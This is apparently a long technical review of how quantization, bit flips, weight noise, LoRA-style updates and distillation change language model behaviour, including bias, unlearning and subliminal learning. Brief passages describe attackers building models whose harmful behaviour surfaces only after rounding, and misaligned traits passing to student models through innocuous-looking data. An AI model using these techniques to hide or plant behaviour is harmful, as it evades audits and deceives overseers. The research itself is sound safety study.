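| Share of open answers with a stereotype | 4-bit version | 2-bit version | 1-bit version |
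|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, independent judge | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Main test, small Qwen judge | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Second test, independent judge | 13.5% | 23.0% | 37.6% |
| Second test, small Qwen judge | 3.5% | 21.9% | 24.9% |

Ferrara concludes that quantized models can pass every standard check and still reach users "measurably more biased". The table supports the claim about passing checks much better than the claim about increased bias. On the main test, the independent judge's rates are nearly flat, and they start at 4 bits, so they don't show whether the unrounded model was less biased. A model can give stereotyped answers and pass multiple-choice tests for reasons unrelated to rounding. Ferrara does treat the increase in bias with compression as provisional.

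The second test is better evidence that heavy rounding increases bias. The independent judge's rate rose from 13.5% in the 4-bit version to 23.0% in the 2-bit version. With about 960 answers at each level, that difference is too large to be chance. The one-bit result is harder to interpret because that version comes from a separately built low-bit model.

The choice of judge strongly affects the results. In a smaller comparison of 160 answers, Claude and Google's Gemini agreed on 85%, but the small Qwen judge's verdicts were uncorrelated with either's. The evidence that reasoning before answering roughly halves the rate of stereotypes in Qwen3.6 and has little effect in Gemma came from the same small judge, so that result needs checking too. When an independent judge graded 48 one-bit answers that the small judge had marked as stereotyped, it found no biased content in 10.

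Ferrara's explanation for the difference between the tests is that safety training gives some behaviors a wide margin. A model switches from declining a stereotype to asserting one when noise in the logits exceeds the lead of the safer continuation. If the noise follows a bell curve and doubles with each bit removed, the chance of a switch is:

| Lead of the safer continuation | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 1 | Noise of 2 |
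|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 8 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.003% |

Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, so refusals may have a wide margin, while avoiding stereotypes in ordinary advice may have a narrow one. This is consistent with Dutta and colleagues, who found that answers with narrow margins flip first. But if this explanation is right, stereotypes should also become more common as precision falls, and the independent judge found no clear increase on the main test.

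Earlier studies also disagree with one another. Ferrara's review of them cites Marcuzzi and colleagues (2026), who found across 13 benchmarks that aggressive quantization slightly increased stereotyping in generated text, reduced toxicity and left sentiment unchanged. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) found that 3-bit rounding turned 6–21% of previously unbiased BBQ answers into stereotyped ones, a much larger change than in Ferrara's scores, which held steady. Hua and colleagues (2026) showed that both kinds of result can arise because flips in opposite directions often cancel in the total, even when the changes for particular social groups are large. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) reported weaker alignment across 66 quantized models. The models, bit widths and tests differ too much to support a general conclusion that quantization is safe or unsafe.

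Calibration data may contribute to the problem. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use this sample text to decide which errors matter most, and Ferrara points out that developers choose it to preserve general ability and include no examples of the behavior that safety tests measure. An attacker can also prepare a model whose harmful behavior appears only after rounding.

In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), an article for Tech Policy Press, Ferrara argues that safety evaluations should state the precision they tested and include open-ended answers in several languages. The unlearning results support the first recommendation more strongly than the bias results do, because they compare the same models before and after rounding. Evaluators should measure the precision they state, since the labels on quantized models exaggerate the compression by 11–40%, according to the measurements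 in *QuantiBias*. The article claims that the labels understate the compression by a factor of 3 to 14, but that is about how many times smaller the files are than the 16-bit versions. Evaluators would also need to state the precision of the calculations, which the software may carry out in 16 or in 4 bits for the same file.

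## Disturbing weights: hardware faults, random noise and small deliberate updates

Rounding to the nearest level usually moves a weight by at most half a step. A hardware fault can move a weight further because it can flip any bit of the stored number. The effects of these faults therefore show which bits a network depends on.

### Flipped bits

In float16, a weight of 0.02 has the exponent field 01001, or 9. Flipping a single bit gives these values:

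| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.02 |
| Top exponent bit (worth 16) | 1,311 |
| Second exponent bit (worth 8) | 0.00008 |
| Third exponent bit (worth 4) | 0.32 |
| Fourth exponent bit (worth 2) | 0.08 |
| Last exponent bit (worth 1) | 0.01 |
| First mantissa bit | 0.028 |
| Last mantissa bit | 0.01999 |

Nearly all the weights of a language model are smaller than 1 in size, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536 in float16 and by about 3 × 10^38 in bfloat16. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on how much other flips can change a weight. A sign flip changes it by twice its size, and a mantissa flip by at most half its size. An exponent flip from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight, which changes it less than pruning would by setting it to zero.

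In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three language models with 4 to 9 billion weights while the models answered test questions. To compare bit positions, they flipped bits in activations, which were also in float16. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.0% without faults and 62.8% with a flip in the top exponent bit of one activation. With flips in the other 15 positions, it scored between 80.5% and 92.9%. Some of these scores are well above the fault-free score, so the differences among those positions are probably mostly noise.

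The top exponent bit can account for nearly all of the average damage in this test. Flipping it causes a loss of 21.2 points, and one random flip in 16 hits it, so this bit alone would produce an average loss of about 1.3 points per random flip. The measured loss from flips at random positions was also 1.3 points.

Weight flips did similar damage. One random flip per run lowered Phi's score from 84.0% to 81.7% on BoolQ and from 54.3% to 50.6% on HumanEval, a programming test. In tasks with long answers, weight flips did more harm than activation flips, because a faulty weight affects every later token while a faulty activation occurs in only one step.

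A mixture-of-experts version of Phi lost 0.7 points on science questions when a weight flipped, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary version. Huang, Di and Li explain that the model used only 20–30% of its experts on these tests, so many faults were in weights that were not used to produce the answer. The same faults could affect answers to other questions.

### How many errors a model tolerates

Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in both the weights and the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a small bfloat16 model from Meta. They restricted the errors to one bit position at a time and ran each test 100 times. Sign and mantissa errors had little effect until they reached a rate of about one in 100,000. Errors in the top exponent bit could ruin the model at a rate of one in a trillion:

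| Error rate in the top exponent bit | Expected flips in 100 runs | Runs that fell to near-guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^12 | about 15 | 1 |
| 1 in 10^11 | about 150 | 10 |

A single flip can break the model, but only about one in 15 of these flips did so. Nearly all of the flips were in activations, because each run involved about 156 billion activations and only 1 billion weights. The results at these low rates are therefore weak evidence about the weights.

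When errors could occur at any bit position, one error per billion bits reduced the larger Llama-3.1-8B to chance accuracy in every run. The same rate had essentially no effect on ResNet-50, an image classifier. Ko and colleagues suggest that attention spreads a corrupted value to other tokens and that skip connections preserve it across layers. Size may also contribute, since Llama-3.1-8B has about 300 times as many weights as ResNet-50 and so gets more errors at the same rate.

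Their repair method gives more direct evidence that a number's rough size matters more than its digits. It divides possible values into ranges, such as 2 to 4, and stores extra bits from which the hardware can recover each value's range. If an error moves a value into a different range, the hardware replaces it with a standard value from the original range. The digits are still wrong, but Llama-3.2-1B kept working at up to one error per million bits. Without protection, most runs collapsed at a thousandth of that rate.

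The number format matters for the same reason. Huang, Di and Li found that quantized integers recovered best from bit flips, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. In an 8-bit integer grid, a flip moves a weight by at most 128 steps, about the size of the largest weight that shares its scale. Float32 and bfloat16 both have 8 exponent bits, but these are a quarter of the bits in float32 and half of those in bfloat16, so a random flip is less likely to hit an exponent bit in float32.

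Hardware detects and corrects most memory errors, but not all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the work 72 times in 54 days. Other errors are silent, meaning the hardware does not report them. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites a report that such errors disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models every one to two weeks.

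They also simulated faults by flipping bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while a 60-million-weight model trained for 1,000 steps. Only flips in the top five of bfloat16's eight exponent bits measurably changed the final loss. In a further experiment on the upper exponent bits and the sign bit, every faulty run ended with different weights from the fault-free run, though the loss usually stayed close to normal.

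### Random noise on every weight

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made small changes to all the weights at once, whereas bit flips make large changes to a few. They changed each weight by adding an independent random number drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 0.005, so a typical change to a weight of 0.02 is 25%. They made hundreds of noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and tested every copy.

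They define the solution density as the probability that a noisy copy beats the original by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ is the list of original weights, ε the noise and s the test score. With m = 0, this is the share of copies that score at least as well as the original:

| Test | 0.5 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 64% |
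| Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) | 8% | 60% |

Gan and Isola conclude that a dense "thicket" of specialists surrounds the weights of a large pretrained model. In their view, a large model has so many good weights nearby that random guessing can find them, while a small model needs careful training to do so.

Chance could produce a density of about 60% without any specialists, though. Suppose that noise changes 20 of a model's 200 answers between right and wrong, and each change is equally likely to go either way. The noisy copy then scores at least as well as the original 59% of the time. The rise from 0% to 64% may therefore be mostly because this amount of noise ruins small models and leaves large ones about as good as before.

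Larger margins are a stricter test. In the same example, a gain of five percentage points requires 15 of the 20 changes to be improvements, which happens by chance about 2% of the time. Gan and Isola report that the density at a five-point margin also rises with model size. But it would rise too if noise went from harmful to harmless as models grew, so the evidence for specialists depends on how far the density exceeds the level expected by chance.

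To test for specialization, Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies of each model on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry. They subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1. A result near 0 means the same copies do well on every task, while a result near 1 means a copy's rank on one task does not predict its rank on another. The result rose with model size, which they take as evidence of specialists. But random scores would also give a result near 1, so this measure cannot distinguish specialists from copies that did well on a task by chance.

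A method called RandOpt typically creates 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on 200 training questions, keeps the best 50 and takes a vote among their answers to each new question. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods, which train a model by rewarding good answers. For the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, 19.0 points of RandOpt's gain came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in a format the grader rejected, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

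### Getting the same gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced these gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then asked whether the gains required any change to the weights. Their alternative leaves the weights unchanged and adds a random number to each token's logit. Each copy keeps the same random numbers for every question, so one copy might always slightly favor "so" and disfavor "therefore". The selection and voting work as before.

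They also tried ordinary repeated sampling, in which the original model answers each question 50 times and the most common answer wins. These are the scores for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model:

| Task | Original | Noise on weights | Noise on logits | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
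| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.0% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 62.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| ROCStories (short stories) | 64.0% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
| USPTO (types of chemical reaction) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

Noise on weights and noise on logits were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 comparisons across four models and seven tasks. In the other six, noise on logits was better in three and worse in three. For this strong model, most of the gain comes from voting among varied answers, which repeated sampling also provides. Weaker models benefit more from selection. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 scored 12.5% on its own, 24.9% with repeated sampling, 33.2% with noise on weights and 40.4% with noise on logits.

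A higher score on the chemistry benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at chemistry. With either kind of noise, all three Qwen2.5 models scored exactly 31.9%, the same score as always naming the most common type of reaction. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, that was about five times its original score of 6.3%.

Most of the best copies' apparent gain also disappears on new questions. The best noisy copy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gained 11 points on the 200 Countdown questions used for selection, but only 2.4 points on other questions. Luck could produce such a difference. If noise changes 40 of 200 answers at random, the gain has a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the best of several thousand copies would gain about 11. On 200 new questions, the selected copies averaged 69.7%, random copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%.

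Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity between the two kinds of noise with the linear approximation used for the behavioral Hessian, in which small noise ε on the weights shifts the logits by about Jε. In their tests on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, this formula correctly predicted 90% of the changes in the top token at a noise level of 0.001, but only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, so the linear explanation probably does not apply to their measurements.

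Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, found that adding one fixed vector to the activations of each layer can switch a model to a new task or behavior, such as answering in a particular language. Vectors close to the trained one also work. They offer another explanation of specialists, in which noise on the weights produces one when it happens to push the activations into this working range.

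The test covered nine behaviors in 18 models, with 300 noisy copies at several noise levels. Among the cases with the narrowest working ranges, random search found no copies that still improved the behavior on new inputs. In the widest quarter, it found at least one in 17% of cases. This supports a link between the width of the range and the success of random search. But even there the search usually failed, so specialists in these behaviors are far from dense.

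The original study's main observations hold up. Large models often score about as well after moderate noise is added to every weight, and voting among selected noisy copies improves their scores. The evidence does not show that the copies are specialists with skills the original model lacks. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure near the original weights, and their language experiments only go up to 7 billion weights, while the highest densities occurred at 32 billion.

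### Low-rank updates

Deliberate training can change behavior with far fewer independent numbers than random noise on every weight. The most common method is the low-rank update, or LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank. With r = 1, A is a single column and B a single row. If A is (1, 2) and B is (3, 0, 1), their product is

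| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

For inputs of 1, 1 and 1, the row B gives 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, and multiplying the column A by 4 changes the two outputs by 4 and 8. B therefore determines which input pattern triggers the change, and A determines what the change adds to the output. A rank-8 update combines eight such pairs.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 update to it is the product of two smaller matrices, which together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trained numbers, about 0.4% as many. A rank-1 update has 8,192. Either update can still change every weight in the matrix, but having fewer trained numbers limits which combinations of changes are possible.

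### Compressing a finished update

Engineers can also compress the change that ordinary training has made. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and kept only the sign of each difference, plus one common size for each matrix. They started with the average absolute difference:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
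| Actual change | 0.003 | −0.001 | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Stored change | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.002 | −0.002 |

They then adjusted the common size of each matrix, using a small sample of text, to bring the logits closer to those of the fine-tuned model. The method worked with little loss on models of up to 70 billion weights. For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, they compared it with keeping only the largest low-rank part of the change:

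| Model | Truthfulness test | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.0 | 13.6 |
| Fine-tuned for chat | 45.3 | 22.7 |
| One bit per changed weight | 45.0 | 20.2 |
| Low-rank part, rank 128 | 43.3 | 11.8 |
| Low-rank part, rank 16 | 42.4 | 5.1 |

Keeping only the low-rank part of the weight change made the model worse at mathematics than it was before fine-tuning. Ordinary training had spread the change across many directions, so keeping only a few lost too much. LoRA avoids this problem by limiting the change to low rank from the start, so training reaches different weights.

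The common size has to be set more accurately than the individual changes. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) reports that performance can fall steeply when the common size moves slightly away from the average. Errors in individual weights' changes can cancel out, but an error in the common size affects the whole matrix in the same direction.

Dropping most of the update can work for a similar reason to rounding. DARE, a 2023 method, randomly deletes 90% or more of the individual changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. Suppose an output adds up 4,096 equal changes. Keeping a random tenth of them and multiplying each by ten preserves the total on average, with a typical error of about 5%.

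BitDelta rounds much more coarsely than the 4-bit quantization that undid unlearning, yet it preserves most of the effect of fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights unchanged and rounds only the update, using a grid scaled to the update's size. Ordinary quantization scales its grid to the full weights, which can be hundreds of times larger than a small update.

### How few numbers can change a behavior

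Gröger and colleagues reduced the update further by training only one vector per layer and adding it to the activations for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA. For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the vectors had about 40,000 numbers in total and the LoRA update had 9.2 million.

They also split the effect of each trained LoRA update into an average effect, the same for every input, and a part that varied with the input. The average effect alone kept 85% of the gain on the tasks and the varying part alone kept 61%, so their contributions overlap.

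A constant vector cannot contain the solution to each problem, so the original model must already have most of the ability needed to solve them. In a copy of the open model OLMo-2-7B saved after 9 billion tokens of training, a LoRA update could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai, but constant vectors worked for only seven or eight. In a copy saved after 105 billion tokens, constant vectors worked for 38 to 41. Further training had given the model the ability it needed for this much simpler update to work.

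Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer numbers in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the strongest directions in each original weight matrix and chooses random ways of recombining them, which stay fixed. Training adjusts only how much of each recombination to use, and many matrices share the same settings. In bfloat16, 13 settings take up 26 bytes, though using them also requires the original model and the fixed random matrices.

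Training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Training on worked solutions instead gave 83% and 84%, respectively. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on worked solutions has to learn many irrelevant details of wording, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

The gain on GSM8K exaggerates how much mathematics the model learned. In a second experiment, with a different training set and prompt format, the same untrained model scored 88.2% and 13 trained numbers raised this to 91.8%. Much of the first gain may therefore have come from adapting to the test format. The results on six tests together, most of them harder than GSM8K, are more informative:

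| Trained numbers | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (all weights) | 91.7% | 55.2% |

On the six tests, training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the gain from training every weight. Those numbers hold only 208 bits, far too few to store solutions to thousands of problems, so they must mainly redirect abilities the model already had. That fits the results of Gröger and colleagues, although both studies used tasks for which the original models were well prepared. An update that teaches many new facts would need more bits.

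The following table compares the size of these updates for one matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, storing ordinary numbers in 16 bits:

| Kind of update | What it stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16.8 million numbers | 34 MB |
| BitDelta | 16.8 million signs and one number | 2.1 MB |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 numbers | 131 kB |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 numbers | 16 kB |
| TinyLoRA, smallest reported above | 13 numbers for the whole model | 26 bytes |

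### Random and chosen directions

It may seem contradictory that a model can tolerate noise on billions of weights and yet change its behavior when training adjusts 13 numbers. The explanation is that random changes mostly cancel, while training coordinates them. Suppose that an output adds up 10,000 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1:

| Change to each weight | Change in the output |
|---|---|
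| 0.01 up or down at random | typically about 1 |
| 0.01 up for every weight | 100 |

Every weight moves equally far in both cases, but the coordinated change has 100 times the effect. In general, if a model has d weights and the changes are small enough for the linear approximation to hold, a change in the most effective direction moves an output about √d times as far as typical random noise of the same total size. For a model with 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000.

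The quadratic formula for the behavioral loss gives a similar result, because a random step raises the loss, on average, as much as an equally long step in a direction with the average eigenvalue. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and 1,000 directions have an eigenvalue of 1 while the rest have 0. The average eigenvalue is then one in a million, so a step along one of the 1,000 sensitive directions raises the loss a million times as much as a typical random step of the same length. Random noise therefore mainly measures the average curvature and may not reveal a few very sensitive directions.

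Unlearning is a practical example of a small deliberate update. The noise that Gan and Isola used is about 5,000 times as large as the unlearning update to Llama-3.1-8B, yet large Qwen models often kept their scores under that noise. This comparison is rough because the models and tests differ. Unlearning can also survive 8-bit rounding, even though the rounding errors are larger than the update, partly because those errors mostly point in unrelated directions.

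Gröger and colleagues compared directions more directly by rotating their trained vectors and measuring how much of the gain remained. Across the nine behaviors, the vectors kept 90% of the gain when turned by up to 34°, and half when turned by up to 50°. For four of these behaviors, such as answering in a set language, the researchers also turned each vector toward the one trained for another behavior. The limits then fell to 13° and 26°, so the gain was much more sensitive to changes in a direction that had its own effect on behavior.

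A random direction will almost never fall within 50° of a useful one, although that tolerance is wide for a deliberate search. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. For a single layer with 1,536 activations, the chance that a random vector lies within 50° of a given one is less than one in 10^170. The noise in the copies that improved a behavior probably had only a small component in a useful direction, which could be enough because any improvement counted as a success.

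The same geometry weakens another piece of evidence against thickets. Dufour and colleagues found that the directions of the best 50 noisy copies were no more alike than those of random copies. Even if one direction caused every improvement, selecting the best 50 of 5,000 copies would raise the average cosine between their directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) by only about one billionth. The selected copies would therefore look unrelated whether or not they shared a useful direction. The results on new questions are much better evidence that selection found little real skill.

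Tests with random noise therefore help predict the effect of accidental errors spread evenly over the weights. They cannot show that every small change is safe. Gradients can find sensitive directions efficiently, but only for an output that someone has chosen to measure. If a behavior appears only on inputs outside the probe set, the gradient calculation omits it, and random noise is unlikely to find a direction that affects it.

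## Copying behavior into new weights: what distillation carries over

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, whereas pruning, rounding and fine-tuning all start from the original weights. Developers mostly use it to turn a large model into a smaller, cheaper one. Because the student usually ends up with quite different weights, distillation also tests how much of a model's behavior another network can learn from the teacher's outputs alone.

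### Hard labels and soft labels

The student can learn from text that the teacher wrote, which provides a hard label at each position, the single token the teacher picked. It can also learn from soft labels, which give the teacher's probability for every possible next token.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. After "The cat slept on the", the teacher gives "sofa" a probability of 0.6, "mat" 0.3 and "moon" 0.1, while an untrained student gives each of them one third. A training step moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. If the teacher happened to write "sofa", the targets from the hard label are 1, 0 and 0:

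| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from the hard label | Push from the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.60 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +0.27 |
| mat | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| moon | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.23 |

The hard label pushes "mat" and "moon" down equally, although the teacher gives "mat" three times the probability of "moon". The soft label leaves "mat" almost unchanged and pushes "moon" down. Many hard labels sampled from the same context would average out to the soft label, but most long contexts occur only once in the training text. Hard labels are easier to get because they require only the teacher's text.

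In the standard soft-label method, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2015, engineers also divide both models' logits by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 4, the teacher's probabilities become 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26, so errors on unlikely tokens count for more. In a newer variant, the student writes the text itself and the teacher supplies the probabilities for each position, so the student is also corrected on its own mistakes, which text written by the teacher would not contain.

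The type of label affects how confident the student becomes. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that students trained only on the teacher's top choice predicted that choice with the right degree of confidence, while students trained on the full probabilities were underconfident by this measure. A perfect copy of the teacher would also be underconfident, because it would give "sofa" a probability of 0.6 even though "sofa" is the teacher's top choice every time. Training on top choices alone discards the teacher's uncertainty.

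### Accuracy without agreement

A student can match its teacher's accuracy and still make different predictions. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished accuracy from fidelity, which is how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's. They mostly used image classifiers and often gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so that an exact match was possible.

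Distillation worked as expected with a small network and handwritten digits. The teacher had learned from only 200 images and was about 85% accurate, and with enough training images the student gave the same answer as the teacher more than 99% of the time. With a larger network and 100 kinds of object, agreement stayed far lower. When the researchers used relatively few images for distillation, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree. Adding more images raised the agreement and lowered the student's accuracy. Stanton and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to optimization: training did not find weights that matched the teacher, even though such weights existed.

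The researchers also warn that a student can agree with its teacher more often without copying it, since any two accurate models agree on many inputs. To separate copying from general skill, they compare the student with a second student, distilled in the same way from an independent teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher equally often, the agreement comes from their accuracy.

Later work has partly revised these conclusions. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teacher also gained more from distillation, although agreement never reached 100%.

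Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, used distillation to train language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, distillation improved the smallest Qwen2.5 model's mathematics results by 10.4%, but the 7-billion-weight model's by only 0.2%. Students that scored higher on the mathematics tests did not agree with their teachers significantly more often, and good students did not always follow the teacher's reasoning steps. The agreement result compares students with one another, so it does not show how often a typical student agreed with its teacher. The training was also light, using rank-8 LoRA for three or four passes through the data.

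*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites other work on language models in which high accuracy did not guarantee high agreement. According to *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026), distillation can also change a model's social biases in ways that standard performance tests miss. Ferrara suspected that heavy rounding could do the same.

### Subliminal learning

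A student can also acquire traits that its training data does not appear to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The basic experiment has five steps, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. The researchers add an instruction to a language model, such as "You love cats". This is the teacher.
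2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except such numbers and the separators between them.
4. They fine-tune a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining replies.
5. They ask the student what its favorite animal is.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and collected 2,000 answers in each condition:

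| Model | Answers that name the cat |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher without the instruction | 2.9% |
| Fine-tuned on numbers from the cat-loving teacher | 91.1% |

The control in the second row shows that fine-tuning on numbers does not by itself create a preference for cats, so the difference must come from the teacher's instruction.

Cloud and colleagues also looked for a hidden meaning in the numbers. As Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, neither language models acting as judges nor models given thousands of the examples in their prompt could identify the trait from the data. The effect therefore seems to require training on the data, not just reading it. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when they replaced the numbers with computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait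 was misaligned behavior instead of a favorite animal.

They also built a much simpler version with a classifier of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and a few auxiliary outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognize digits, and its training ignores the auxiliary outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights and sees only random noise images, on which it learns to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs. It never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's ten digit outputs. Li and colleagues repeated this experiment with several controls:

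| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different initial weights | 9.5% |
| No distillation | 8.4% |
| Same initial weights, only the auxiliary output layer trained | 8.4% |
| Same initial weights, only the earlier layers trained | 73.1% |

Guessing gives about 10% accuracy. The student does better than that only if it shares the teacher's initial weights and training can change the layers that feed both kinds of output.

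### The argument from shared initial weights

Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer must occur under idealized conditions. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs on the distillation inputs then shift by approximately JΔ, where J is the Jacobian from the theory of flat directions. If the student's loss is the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, averaged over n inputs and halved, its first training step is

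student's step = η JᵀJΔ/n = ηHΔ

Here η is the learning rate and H is the behavioral Hessian on the distillation inputs. The dot product of this step with Δ is ηΔᵀHΔ, which equals η/n times the squared length of JΔ. It is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's change affects these outputs. In that case the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, even if the inputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned.

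A model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Let its task output be a + 2b and its auxiliary output 3a + b. Training raises the teacher's task output, and each student then takes the shortest route to the teacher's auxiliary output:

| | a, b | Task output | Auxiliary output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher after training | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
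| Student from the shared start, after matching | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A different start | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Student from the different start, after matching | 0.55, −1.15 | −1.75 | 0.5 |

The student that starts from the same weights as the teacher improves on the task by half as much as the teacher did. For the other student, the difference between its auxiliary output and the teacher's comes mostly from their different starting weights, and reducing that difference makes the student's task output worse.

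The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee alignment once the teacher has moved far from its starting weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined multi-step training in 100 runs of the digit experiment. At each step, they compared the gradient for matching the auxiliary outputs with the gradient for recognizing digits. The two were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. For comparison, the cosine between two random directions in a network of this size (about 270,000 weights) averages zero and typically has a magnitude of around 0.002.

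This small overlap accounts for the effect. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from every update, the student's average accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, but it matched the teacher's auxiliary outputs just as well as before. Two students can therefore match the teacher equally closely on the distillation inputs even though only one of them can read digits.

### Does the student learn a single direction?

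Researchers disagree about how subliminal learning works in language models, and the digit experiment does not settle the question. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student mostly learns one steering vector, a constant vector added to the activations, like those Gröger and colleagues trained.

Blank and colleagues first measured how the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations on average. They then measured how fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's. The two shifts became increasingly similar during training, while a student trained on ordinary numbers showed little similarity. The researchers also intervened at both ends:

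- When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.
- When they dropped the instruction and added the shift to the teacher directly, the student acquired the preference.
- When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared.
- When they added the student's shift to the original model, it expressed the preference without any training.

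On this account, a vector that makes "cat" more likely also shifts the probabilities of numbers. These shifts have no meaning, but the student can reproduce them by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. Another model represents cats differently, so the same numbers do not teach it its own cat vector. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the ones that a steering vector could make the model favor were mostly the ones that students came to favor. However, the vector is not a full explanation, because part of the preference remained after the vector was removed from the student.

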